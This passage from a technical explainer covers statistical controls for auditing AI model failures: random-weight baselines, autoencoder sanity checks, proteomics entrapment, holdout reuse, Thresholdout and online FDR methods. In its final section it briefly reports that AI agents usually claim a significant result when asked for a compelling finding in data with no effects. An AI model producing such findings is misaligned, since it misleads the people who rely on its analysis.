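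Comparing a trained network with one that has random weights also differs from a permutation test, in which shuffled labels are exchangeable with the real ones if the null hypothesis is true. Trained and untrained networks are already known to differ, so rejecting the hypothesis that they are interchangeable is uninformative by itself. The useful result is how much higher the trained network scores. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, therefore calls its random-weight models a matched reference rather than a permutation null.

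Some comparisons cannot detect what the researcher is looking for. Méloux and colleagues list random rotations of the representations as a possible null, but a standard linear probe can undo a rotation. The probe would score about the same on every rotated version, so the test would find nothing even in a network that had learned a great deal. Rotations are better suited to testing claims about individual neurons, because a rotation mixes neurons together.

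A badly matched control can reverse a conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often reasonable changes to an analysis alter the claim about which parts of a model (the *circuit*) produce a behaviour. The claim changed in 73% of comparisons for circuits the analysis found and in 68% for random circuits, so the random ones looked more stable. But random circuits with over 1,000 connections touched every component of the model and could lead to only one claim, so they looked stable by default. Among circuits of equal size, the claim changed in 27% of comparisons for the circuits the analysis found and in 42% for the random ones.

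A cautious approach is to require a finding to beat several controls. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data and describes the choice of null as one of its most consequential decisions. Its strictest check takes the 95th percentile from each family of nulls and compares the result with the highest of them. This protects against choosing a convenient null, but it doesn't help if every family omits the same rival explanation.

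Suppose an auditor finds that a probe on a model's activations predicts which questions the model will miss. Shuffling the errors shows that the prediction is not luck, and the auditor concludes that the model has an internal signal of difficulty. The auditor can test this conclusion by feeding the same questions to untrained versions of the model and training the same kind of probe on their activations to predict the *trained* model's errors. If these probes do as well, the original probe may have picked up only properties of the text, such as its length. Length could still be useful for describing the failures, but the auditor would have no evidence of an internal signal. Enkhbayar's knockoff study of autoencoder features had no such control.

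### Readable features in random networks

Researchers have run the same check on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into more interpretable features. To score these features, researchers often have a language model write an explanation of each one from passages where it is active. A language model then uses the explanation to predict whether words highlighted in other passages activate the feature. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the feature's score.

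In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. The interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, and the gap was wider in the smallest. They also ran a control in which each occurrence of a word received a new random embedding, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to the level of guessing, so the scoring method does not give high scores to everything.

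The explanations of features in the random networks were often correct. One feature in an untrained network responded to the word "papers", and its explanation described that word. Such a feature reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different words activated each feature. Features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks tended to respond to one or a few. They claim only that a high average explanation score doesn't show that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones, not that autoencoders find nothing more.

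Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed some of its weights at random values, or kept them close to random starting values, and trained the rest. These autoencoders scored nearly the same as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model. Part of each autoencoder still learns, so these baselines are not entirely empty. But the small gaps show that the usual scores depend little on whether the autoencoder was free to learn its features' directions.

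They also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When the features varied widely in frequency, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of them, although the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

A possible remedy is to retrain the autoencoder from a different random start and check whether the feature reappears. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, did this with 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing features that almost never reappeared did little harm to the reconstructions, while removing far fewer of those that nearly always reappeared did much more harm. Reappearance is therefore a useful addition to the explanation score, since a feature can have a readable explanation and not reappear. But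 it is a limited check for an auditor, because some stable features respond to single words. If such a feature is more active on questions that a model misses, the word itself may explain the errors equally well.

### Hiding false sequences among the real ones

An untrained network is a control with nothing learned at all. Most audits contain a mixture of real and useless descriptors, and the JANUS replays left open how a procedure behaves then. Proteomics researchers face the same difficulty when they check software that uses target-decoy competition to limit the FDR. Their solution is called *entrapment*:

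1. Add peptide sequences that cannot be in the sample to the list of real candidates. They may come from an unrelated species or be shuffled versions of the real sequences.
2. Run the software as usual, with its own decoys and a chosen FDR limit. The software has a list of its decoys but no way to identify the entrapment sequences.
3. Count how many of the reported sequences are entrapments. All of these are false reports.

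The count needs careful interpretation because some of the original candidates on the list will also be false. *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* (Wen, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to estimate the FDP from this count. Let *T* be the number of original candidates reported, *E* the number of entrapments reported, and *r* the number of entrapments added per original candidate. The last column of the table applies each formula to a list of 994 originals and 6 entrapments, with *r* = 1 and an FDR limit of 1%.

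| Estimator | Formula | What it can show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | E / (T + E) | That the FDR is too high | 0.6% |
| Combined | E(1 + 1/r) / (T + E) | That the FDR is within the limit | 1.2% |
| Sample | (E/r) / T | Neither | 0.6% |
| Paired | (E + E₁ + 2E₂) / (T + E) | That the FDR is within the limit | 0.9% |

The lower bound counts only the entrapments, so the true FDP is at least that high. A value above 1% is therefore evidence that the software exceeds its limit, but a lower value such as 0.6% is not evidence that the software stays within it. The combined estimator also includes an estimate of the false originals. If r = 1 and a false report is equally likely to be an original or an entrapment, 6 entrapments suggest 6 false originals, or 12 false reports in all. This estimate tends to be too high, because some originals are in the sample and cannot be false reports.

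The sample estimator is meant to measure the FDP among the originals alone, whereas the software was set to limit the FDP over the whole list. Wen and colleagues show that its estimates are usually too low but can also be too high, so it supports neither conclusion.

The paired estimator requires every original to have its own shuffled entrapment. E₁ counts the reported entrapments whose partner scored below the cut-off, and E₂ counts those that outscored a partner that was also above the cut-off. The example assumes that E₁ = 3 and E₂ = 0, and that the other three entrapments scored lower than their partners.

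The formula follows from a symmetry between an original that is absent from the sample and its entrapment, which are equally likely to have the higher score. The original alone then passes as often as the entrapment alone, which gives E₁ false originals. When both pass, the entrapment scores higher half the time, so there are 2E₂ such pairs, each with one false original. Originals that are in the sample usually outscore their entrapments and so add little to either count, which makes the paired estimate tighter than the combined one. Both estimates are upper bounds only on average.

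Wen and colleagues checked the estimators on a known mixture of 18 proteins. They added so many castor bean peptides to the original candidates that almost every candidate was known to be false. The combined and paired estimates agreed closely with a direct count of the false reports, while the sample estimate was much too low.

### Three tools and a 1% limit

Many published checks used the wrong formula. Of the 17 entrapment analyses that Wen and colleagues reviewed, only three supported the conclusion that the software controlled its FDR. Several others treated a small lower bound on the FDR as proof of control.

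The team then tested software for two ways of collecting mass spectrometry data. With data-dependent acquisition, the older and better understood method, established tools generally seemed to stay within their limits. With data-independent acquisition, three popular tools did worse. The table shows how many datasets received each verdict at a 1% limit. "Inconclusive" means the lower bound was below the limit and the paired estimate was above it.

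| Tool | Peptides: passed / inconclusive / failed | Proteins: passed / inconclusive / failed | Highest lower bound for proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | 1 / 8 / 1 | 0 / 3 / 7 | 2.1% |
| Spectronaut | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 10 | 3.0% |
| EncyclopeDIA | 1 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 4 | 6.7% |

Both peptide-level failures occurred on single-cell data, where the lower bounds were 2.3% for DIA-NN and 3.8% for Spectronaut. On that dataset, DIA-NN reported up to 48% more peptides than it would have at an estimated FDP of 1%. Such leniency can make a tool look more sensitive than its competitors.

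The FDR is the average FDP over many datasets, so one dataset with an FDP slightly over the limit could be luck. Failures on all ten datasets are much harder to explain that way.

Madej and Lam raise a more serious objection. They argue that it is circular to use shuffled entrapments to test software that relies on shuffled decoys. If shuffled sequences are poor imitations of real false matches, the decoys and the entrapments will share the fault and the test will not detect it. Wen and colleagues accept part of this, noting for example that shuffled sequences cannot represent mistakes between closely similar peptides. But the lower bound requires only that the entrapments be absent from the sample, so the failures in the table remain valid and the objection applies only to the passes.

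Two 2026 papers on newer tools, *Carafe2 enables high quality in silico spectral library generation* and *ProjDIA*, already report the raw share of entrapments separately from an upper estimate.

### When an early filter removes the controls

A multi-stage procedure can also pass an entrapment test when it should fail. In a cascaded search, the software first compares the spectra with a large protein database, then searches again using only the proteins that looked promising. Yi and Fu (2026), in *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, studied searches that kept a protein only if the first stage found at least two of its peptides.

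Proteins that are really in the sample pass this filter easily, but entrapment proteins pass only by luck, so the second search has many original proteins and few entrapments. New false matches in that search are therefore mostly to original proteins, and they include wrong peptides from proteins that are really there. Few entrapments appear in the final list, so the estimated FDP is too low. The software's own decoys can disappear in the same way, in which case its FDR limit fails too.

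Yi and Fu's repair ties each entrapment to an original protein during filtering, so that both are kept or both are removed. In 100 simulated datasets, filtering entrapments separately made the FDR appear controlled when it was not. With tied entrapments, the estimate closely matched the true FDP and exposed the problem. Tying the decoys to the originals as well brought the search's error rate back to its limit. On two real human gut datasets, the repaired two-stage search found 26% and 52% more peptides than a single search at the same 1% limit.

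### A proposal: hidden descriptors in an audit

An auditor could use entrapment to test a procedure for explaining model failures, though this is a proposal based on the proteomics work, not an established method. Someone other than the auditor copies each of the 41 descriptors in a library, shuffles each copy's labels across the examples, and hides the copies among the originals. The auditor runs the complete procedure, including any decoys it uses and the holdout check, on all 82 descriptors, and only then learns which were shuffled.

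This leaves the real descriptors in place, unlike a replay with shuffled errors, so it could show whether Procedure A becomes too lenient when several real findings lengthen its list. But the enlarged library changes the procedure slightly. BH, for example, would apply the thresholds for 82 tests, so the result would not exactly describe an audit of the original 41.

One run would provide little evidence. If two of ten findings are false, and each of those two is equally likely to be an original or a hidden descriptor, there is a 25% chance that neither is hidden. An automated audit can repeat the process with hundreds of new shuffles and average the results, as Wen and colleagues did with their small dataset, but a human auditor cannot easily do this.

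The estimates also depend on the hidden descriptors resembling the false ones an auditor would propose. In the earlier example, a test that ignored the grouping of questions by document passed the useless descriptor "the document is long" 26% of the time. A hidden partner with freely shuffled labels would pass only 5% of the time. The combined estimator would double that 5% to 10%, but the true total is 31%, so it would miss about two thirds of the false reports. Shuffling the labels of whole documents would correct this.

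Meaning is harder to imitate, because shuffled labels rarely make sense to an auditor or a language model that reads the questions. Either may therefore discard the hidden descriptors early and keep plausible false ones, as in the cascaded search. If the auditor wrote the original descriptors after looking at the errors, the false ones would already fit those errors by luck, while their shuffled partners would not. The method best suits an automated procedure that uses only the label columns of a library fixed in advance.

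Combinations need a different kind of partner. After finding "long chain", a slice-search tool may try "long chain and running text", but most of the hidden descriptors will have dropped out by then. The auditor could replace only the added condition, giving "long chain and a shuffled label". The long chain would give this combination a large lift, so reporting it would be a mistake only if the tool claims that the added condition matters.

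## What repeated searching does to the guarantees, and the known repairs

Shuffling a descriptor's labels shows how well that descriptor could fit the errors by luck, but not how well an auditor could fit them by reading the errors first and writing a descriptor to match. Statisticians call this *adaptive analysis*, which means choosing the next hypothesis after seeing results from the same data. Most of the guarantees described so far assume the auditor fixed the library beforehand.

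### A descriptor written to fit

Suppose again that a model misses 8 of 20 questions. The auditor reads the eight errors and writes the descriptor "mentions a river, a treaty or a date before 1900", which applies to exactly those eight questions. The lift is 100 points. Only one of the 125,970 ways to place eight yes-labels on 20 questions gives this lift, so the p-value is 0.000008, which would pass a Bonferroni correction for 6,000 descriptors.

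The p-value is meaningless, because if the model had missed eight other questions, the auditor would have written a different descriptor to fit those. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) gives a more obvious example, in which a researcher notes the names of 20 random people and then uses the same sample to test the hypothesis that at least 99% of all people have one of those names. The sample supports the hypothesis perfectly because the researcher built the hypothesis from it.

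Most searches are less blatant. Suppose an auditor reads the errors and mentally compares them with 41 independent, useless properties, each of which applies to six of the 20 questions. There is a 53% chance that at least one property has a p-value of 0.018 or less. If the auditor writes down only that one, nobody can correct for the other 40. Shuffling the labels doesn't help, because each shuffle is a single random draw, whereas the reported property is the best of 41.

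### Rerunning the whole search

A fair comparison puts the artificial data through the same search:

1. Run the search on the real errors and record the lift of the descriptor it returns.
2. Shuffle the errors across the questions and run the complete search again, including the writing of new descriptors.
3. Repeat the second step *B* times and count the reruns (*b*) that end with a lift at least as large as the real one.
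4. Calculate p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

In the example with eight errors, every rerun would produce another tailored descriptor with a lift near 100 points, so the p-value would be close to 1. Max-T is the special case in which the search only looks through a fixed library. Even when a search takes a lot of compute, 19 reruns are enough for a p-value of 0.05 if the real search scores higher than all of them.

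The reruns must follow the same procedure as the real search. This is easy for an algorithm, and possible for a language model if each run starts in a fresh session with the same instructions. But a model that can see the audited answers may notice during a rerun that many of those marked wrong are right, and then search differently. To prevent this, the auditor can show it only the questions and the marks, in the real run as well as the reruns. If the auditor tried five prompts for the search and kept the one with the best result, each rerun must also try all five and keep the best.

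A person who has read the real errors can't forget them, and will probably try the same ideas on the shuffled ones. In principle, a team could randomly assign the real data and 19 shuffled versions to 20 people who have never seen the model's answers, but few audits would have the resources to do this.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, reran a search in this way, but for parts of a model rather than descriptors of its errors. They gave the language model Pythia-410M sequences with 50 or 150 copies of a symbol and measured how the count shifted its preference between two answer words. They then searched for a small set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that accounted for the shift. The search ranked all 384 heads, tested the top 192 one at a time, kept 48, and built a set of at most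 12 from these.

To build the null distribution, Li and colleagues repeated the whole search 99 times, each time after randomly swapping the high-count and low-count labels within matched pairs of prompts. The real search scored higher than all 99 reruns, which gives a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 reruns. They could test only one of the four ways of ordering the symbols, because the other three always produce the same prompt for a given count, which leaves only one distinct pair to swap.

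The result is weaker evidence for the chosen heads than it seems. The score measures how much of the shift the heads account for, so it can't exceed the shift. Random swaps cancel most of the shift, which leaves little for any set of heads to account for. The real search could therefore beat every rerun largely because the model responds to the count, which was already clear before the search began.

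In an audit, the explanation "long question about chemistry" could likewise score higher than every rerun on shuffled errors because of length alone, unless the auditor shuffles errors only among questions of similar length.

### Why a holdout set wears out

An auditor who can't rerun the search usually relies on a holdout set. The first descriptor tested on it gets a valid p-value, however the auditor came up with it. Later p-values lose that guarantee once earlier results influence what the auditor tests next.

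In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) bound how much repeated searching raises the chance of a false pass by counting the possible feedback. Suppose any useless descriptor fixed in advance passes the holdout test with probability at most β. If the feedback so far could have taken *M* different values, it can lead the auditor to at most *M* different descriptors. The probability that at least one of them would pass by luck is at most Mβ. A series of *k* yes/no answers can take 2ᵏ values, so *k* bits of feedback can multiply the probability of a lucky pass by up to 2ᵏ.

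For example, an auditor asks which of eight independent, useless descriptors has the largest lift on the holdout set, and then tests that descriptor on the same set at the 5% level. The answer carries three bits, so the bound is 8 × 5% = 40%. The actual probability of a false report is 34%. More detailed feedback can raise this probability further. A lift rounded to the nearest percentage point can take 201 values, so reporting one lift can in principle reveal more information than seven yes/no answers.

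### Five hundred weak clues

The bound describes the worst case, but ordinary methods can also make a holdout set unreliable, as Dwork and colleagues showed in a simulation. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random features and a random yes/no label, then split them evenly between a training set and a holdout set. The features were unrelated to the label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

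The simulated analyst kept a feature only if its correlations with the label in the training and holdout sets had the same sign and were each at least one standard error from zero. The analyst then took the 500 features with the largest training correlations and let them vote on the label. This classifier was over 63% accurate on both sets.

The figure of 63% follows from a short calculation. A useless feature has about a 32% chance of being at least one standard error from zero in each set, and half of the features that are this far from zero in both sets have matching signs. About 5% of the features, or 500, therefore pass. Their average correlation with the label in the holdout set is about 0.015, which is negligible for a single feature. When all 500 vote, the correct label leads by an average of 7.6 votes, with a random spread of about 22, which is enough to get 63% of the holdout labels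 right.

An auditor would make the same mistake by checking the lifts of many properties on the holdout set, combining the promising ones into a rule such as "has at least four of these ten properties", and testing that rule on the same questions. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which rotates the examples used for checking, doesn't solve the problem if the analyst chooses features and evaluates the final classifier on the same data.

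### Fresh questions

The simplest repair is to test each new descriptor on questions that were not used in any earlier decision. This restores the ordinary guarantee for each test, although the auditor still has to correct for the number of tests.

The number of fresh questions needed is proportional to the number of ideas tested. Splitting a holdout set of 60 questions among five descriptors would leave only 12 for each. If the model misses 50% of questions inside a slice and 30% outside, and the slice contains half the questions, a single test at the 5% level needs about 190 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fresh data is therefore most practical when a program can write the questions, as it could for lookups in linked tables.

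Preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses before collecting data, also keeps the tests valid. Nakkiran and Błasiok object that it stops researchers from exploring the data for ideas.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues propose *Thresholdout*, a program that stands between the auditor and the holdout set. The auditor can study the discovery set freely and then submit any quantity that is an average over examples, such as the share of questions that are both long and missed. For each query, the program does the following:

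1. It calculates the average on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the discovery average.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The auditor learns from an answer in the second step only that the discovery figure was roughly right. In both steps, the noise hides the effect of any single holdout question, so replacing one question barely changes the probability of any answer the auditor receives. This property is called *differential privacy* and comes from research on protecting people whose records are in a database. Because the feedback hardly depends on any one question, the auditor can't tailor a descriptor to chance patterns in the holdout set.

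Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set. The number of times the discovery figure is badly wrong can grow nearly as fast as the square of that size.

The theorem is of little use for a small audit. Suppose an auditor wants 41 answers that are all within 10 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. For the theorem to guarantee this, the holdout set must contain about 1.2 million questions. If the 41 averages were fixed in advance, about 370 questions would be enough.

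The evidence that Thresholdout works at practical sizes comes from simulations, not from the theorem, whose settings Dwork and colleagues did not intend for direct use. In the simulation with random labels, they used less cautious settings and a different type of noise, and Thresholdout still prevented the false accuracy of 63%. In a second simulation, 20 of the features were related to the label, and the analyst could still build a good classifier.

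### A limit on accurate answers

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) compares how many adaptively chosen averages different methods can estimate from *n* examples. A method that returns the exact averages in the data can estimate a number roughly proportional to *n*. Adding independent noise to each answer raises this to roughly *n*². A more elaborate method can estimate a number nearly exponential in *n*, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible examples, which is over four trillion if each example has 41 yes/no descriptors and a right/wrong mark.

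Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, and Thomas Steinke and Ullman in related work, showed that no efficient method can guarantee every analyst accurate answers to many more than n² queries. The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that some codes are practically impossible to break. It also assumes a hostile analyst who knows the true distribution of the data and chooses queries to expose the method's mistakes, so an ordinary auditor won't necessarily be misled after n² queries.

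The same paper describes an efficient method for which the required number of examples grows with the number of *rounds* of revision, but only with the logarithm of the number of queries. Proposing 40 descriptors in two batches of 20 therefore requires far fewer examples than revising after every one. Auditors can also ask for less information by checking only whether a descriptor passes, instead of asking for numerical estimates.

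### Yes or no

Dwork and colleagues' second program, *SparseValidate*, answers yes/no questions about the holdout set, such as "Is this lift less than half as large as in the discovery set?" It adds no noise, but stops after a fixed number of yeses. Forty unrestricted yes/no answers can form about a trillion sequences, but only 41 of these contain at most one yes, and 821 contain at most two. The feedback can therefore multiply the failure probability of the 41st question by at most 41 if one yes is allowed, or 821 if two are, rather than by about a trillion.

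In SparseValidate, a yes normally means that a result has failed to hold up. Nakkiran and Błasiok's *Generic Holdout* limits the number of successes instead. The auditor submits a descriptor with a test, learns only whether the holdout set confirms it, and stops after *k* confirmations. If the auditor makes at most *s* attempts and each test has a false-positive probability of at most *p*, the probability of any false confirmation is at most

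sᵏ × p.

With k = 1, this is the Bonferroni correction. Until the first confirmation, every reply is "no", so the replies can't steer the auditor's choice of descriptors. The discovery set and the auditor's own thinking already determine the sequence of descriptors the auditor would try.

The last column of the next table gives the approximate number of holdout questions needed for an 80% chance of confirming the descriptor with the 20-point difference described above, while keeping the probability of any false confirmation at or below 5%.

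| Attempts (s) | Confirmations before stopping (k) | Threshold for each test | Holdout questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 190 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.0012 | 400 |
| 41 | 2 | 0.00003 | 600 |
| 41 | 3 | 0.0000007 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00005 | 570 |

Each further confirmation requires about 200 more questions, but raising the number of attempts from 41 to 1,000 requires only about 170 more. Giving each of 41 descriptors its own fresh set of 400 questions would take over 16,000 questions.

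The guarantee fails if the auditor sees the p-value or the lift, so someone else has to keep the holdout set. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that journals could do this for researchers. The method also doesn't estimate the size of a confirmed lift. The auditor needs another set of questions for that, because luck has probably inflated the measured lift of a descriptor that has just passed a strict test.

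Thresholdout uses up some of its budget each time a discovery result fails to hold up, and an auditor who writes descriptors to fit the discovery errors will have many such failures. The Generic Holdout can tolerate a very large number of them, but it does not show which failures were near misses, and that information could help the auditor improve an idea.

### A budget for an open-ended list

BH needs all the p-values before it reports anything, so someone who expects to keep proposing descriptors can't use it in the usual way. *Alpha-investing* decides after each test. It starts with an allowance of error, and each test uses up some of it while each discovery restores some. Chung and colleagues chose it for SliceFinder because the number of slices isn't known when the search begins. Alpha-investing limits the *marginal FDR*, the average number of false findings divided by the average number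 of findings.

LORD, a later method by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, controls the FDR itself. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, works through five tests with made-up p-values and a limit of 5%. The starting budget is 0.005, and each discovery adds 0.045. A fixed schedule spreads each amount over the tests that follow it. The first of these tests gets about 5.35% of the amount, and the next four get about 1.16%, 0.99%, 0.82% and 0.70%.

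| Test | P-value | How the threshold arises | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 5.35% of 0.005 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.048 | 1.16% of 0.005, plus 5.35% of 0.045 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.99% of 0.005, plus 1.16% of 0.045 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.82% of 0.005, plus 0.99% and 5.35% of 0.045 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.70% of 0.005, plus 0.82% and 1.16% of 0.045 | 0.00093 | No |

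Testing each hypothesis at the 5% level would have added the second one to the list. BH at 5% would report the same two hypotheses as LORD, but only after the fifth test.

With LORD, the order of the tests matters. A descriptor with a p-value of 0.001 would fail if tested first but pass if tested second, right after a discovery. With this budget and schedule, 40 tests without a discovery lower the threshold to about 0.000005, roughly 240 times stricter than a Bonferroni correction for 41 tests. An auditor who expects only a few dozen tests should choose a schedule that uses up the budget faster, and must choose it before starting.

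LORD's guarantee requires the p-value of a useless hypothesis to be independent of earlier results. Reusing the same holdout examples breaks this condition if earlier results shape later hypotheses, and LORD doesn't correct for that. Sargsyan therefore gives every hypothesis its own validation examples, so with *m* hypotheses each gets only about 1/*m* of the data.

Sargsyan designed the software for AI systems that propose and test hypotheses automatically. Its testing function always updates the error budget, so a program that uses it can't run a test and leave a failure uncounted. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, the FDR was about 1% with LORD and 41% when every test used the 5% level. An FDR so far below the 5% limit suggests that LORD missed real effects that a less strict rule would have found.

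SliceFinder's error budget doesn't account for its first step, which discards slices whose effect is too small. SliceFinder then tests the remaining slices on the same data. Suppose the filter keeps the 10% of useless slices with the largest effects, and all the slices are the same size. A test at the 5% level will then pass about half of the useless slices that remain. Alpha-investing can't correct for this because it assumes that a useless slice has only a 5% chance of passing such a test.

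### Tests by betting

An auditor may also want to keep adding questions until the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, this raises the false-report rate. For example, checking a 5% test after each of ten equal batches raises the rate to about 19%.

A *betting test* lets the auditor stop at any time. For each bet, the auditor draws a fresh pair of questions, one inside the slice and one outside. The auditor wins if the model misses only the inside question, loses if it misses only the outside one, and otherwise gets the stake back. If the two error rates are equal, wins and losses are equally likely, so the game is fair. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction *v* of the current wealth on each pair, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1 + *v* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *v*.

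In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting wealth is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore report the descriptor as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with a false-report probability of at most 5%. The wealth at any stopping point is an e-value, meaning it averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

If the auditor stakes half of the wealth each time, eight wins without a loss bring it to 25.6, past the threshold of 20. With one loss, reaching the threshold takes ten wins. A one-sided test on a number of decisive pairs fixed in advance would accept five wins out of five, so being free to stop at any time requires more wins at this stake. Staking everything would also pass 20 after five wins, but a single loss would leave the auditor with nothing to stake.

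*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) uses bets to test which concepts, such as "stripes", an image classifier's predictions depend on. One of its tests compares an image's real score for a concept with a score redrawn from its distribution given the other concepts, as in the conditional randomization test. The wealth from these bets grows faster for concepts with a stronger influence, so concepts can also be ranked by the number of images the test needs.

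For a library of *L* descriptors, a version of BH finds the largest *r* for which the top *r* e-values are all at least L/(qr), and reports those *r* descriptors. A useless descriptor on that list has an e-value *e* of at least L/(qr), so its share of the list, 1/r, is at most qe/L. Since a useless descriptor's e-value averages at most 1, each one adds at most q/L to the FDR, which is therefore at most *q*. Unlike the proofs for BH on p-values, this proof makes no assumption about how the descriptors overlap. But reporting a single descriptor out of 41 at q = 0.10 requires an e-value of at least 410, which takes 15 straight wins at half stakes.

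The auditor can change the stake after each result, as long as they set it before seeing the next pair. If those results inspire a new descriptor, the auditor must test it starting again from a wealth of 1, on questions whose answers they haven't seen.

### Choosing the threshold afterwards

Auditors often want to see the results before deciding how long a list to report. If they run BH with limits of 5%, 10% and 20% and keep the most appealing list, the chosen limit is no longer guaranteed. *Simultaneous FDP bounds* hold for many possible lists at once, so auditors can choose among those lists after seeing the results.

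If a library has 41 independent descriptors and all of them are useless, the number with a p-value below a given threshold follows a binomial distribution.

| P-value threshold | Limit on false reports | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 1.6% |

The chances in the last column add up to about 2.5%, so all three limits hold at once in at least 97% of audits. If some descriptors are real, fewer are useless and the limits still hold. Suppose 3, 6 and 12 descriptors pass the three thresholds. The auditor can say with 97% confidence that at least 2 of the 3, 4 of the 6 and 7 of the 12 are real, and can then choose which list to report.

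When descriptors overlap, the auditor can get the limits by shuffling the errors jointly for all descriptors and counting how many descriptors pass each threshold in each shuffle. As with max-T, the guarantee then requires the useless descriptors to behave as they would if no descriptor were real. Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari developed a more general method that covers every subset of the library, including subsets the auditor picks by subject.

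Short lists may get no useful bound. For example, if only two descriptors pass at 0.01, both could be false. The bounds also cover only the original library, not a 42nd descriptor that the auditor writes after seeing the results.

### Filtering a finished list

An FDR limit applies to the list as reported, and removing entries can raise the share that is false. In the linked-table audit, five of the six findings were versions of "long chain". If only the sixth, "late rows", had been false, the FDP would have been 1/6, or 17%. Merging the five versions to avoid repetition would leave two entries and raise the FDP to 50%, even though the merged list describes the evidence more fairly.

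A holdout check can do the same if it has too few examples to confirm the real findings, as in the earlier list of nine real findings and one false one.

One solution is to apply BH to the holdout p-values of the descriptors that reach the second stage. The discovery set has already determined that list, so the holdout test is a new audit of a fixed library, and BH limits its FDR under the usual conditions. The auditor could instead control the familywise error rate, since a list with no false reports still has none after filtering. Simultaneous bounds that cover every subset also remain valid after filtering.

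### What to fix and what to record

Each repair requires the auditor to fix something in advance and to account for ideas that didn't work out.

| Method | What the auditor fixes in advance | What the auditor must account for |
|---|---|---|
| Max-T, BH, simultaneous bounds | The whole library | Every descriptor considered in the light of the tested errors |
| Rerunning the search | The search procedure | Every abandoned version of the search |
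| Thresholdout, SparseValidate | The maximum number of queries and the budget | Every query |
| Generic Holdout | The maximum numbers of attempts and confirmations | Every attempt |
| Alpha-investing, LORD | The spending rule, but not the number of tests | Every test, in order |
| Betting tests | The number of descriptors, but not the number of questions | Every descriptor on which the auditor placed bets |

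An auditor needs to count a dropped idea only if it was dropped after a look at the holdout set. Dropping an idea after looking only at the discovery set does no harm to a test on an untouched holdout set.

With LORD, leaving out a failed test also makes later tests too lenient. If the second of Sargsyan's five tests went unrecorded, the third would be treated as the second, and its threshold would rise from 0.00057 to 0.00247. Thresholdout, SparseValidate and the Generic Holdout avoid this problem if a program keeps the holdout set and counts the queries, because the auditor can then see the data only through that program.

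## What has been observed when people and AI agents keep searching

The proofs about repeated searching describe the worst case. In a simulation by Dwork and colleagues, an analyst who had already consulted the holdout set built a useless classifier that seemed 63% accurate. Machine-learning researchers have reused test sets for years with far less overfitting. But AI agents usually report a significant result when someone asks them for a compelling finding in data that contain no effects. Almost all of this evidence concerns data analysis in general, not audits of model failures, so its relevance to an audit depends on which of these situations the audit resembles.

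### Test sets that survived years of reuse

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that repeatedly choosing the model with the lowest error on a test set makes that error look too low. To measure this effect, researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) found that the best models increased their lead on the new images. If years of tuning had fitted models to accidents of the old images, the newest models should have lost most of their advantage. Accuracy was lower on the new images, which the paper attributes to a small difference between the two sets. Researchers had probably tuned more models on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, because CIFAR-10 is small and takes little compute, but *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found no more overfitting from reuse on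 CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

In machine-learning competitions run by the company Kaggle, entrants see their scores on public test data while they work, but the final ranking is based on private data. Roelofs and colleagues studied about a hundred of these competitions in 2019 and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the public rankings also predicted the private ones well.

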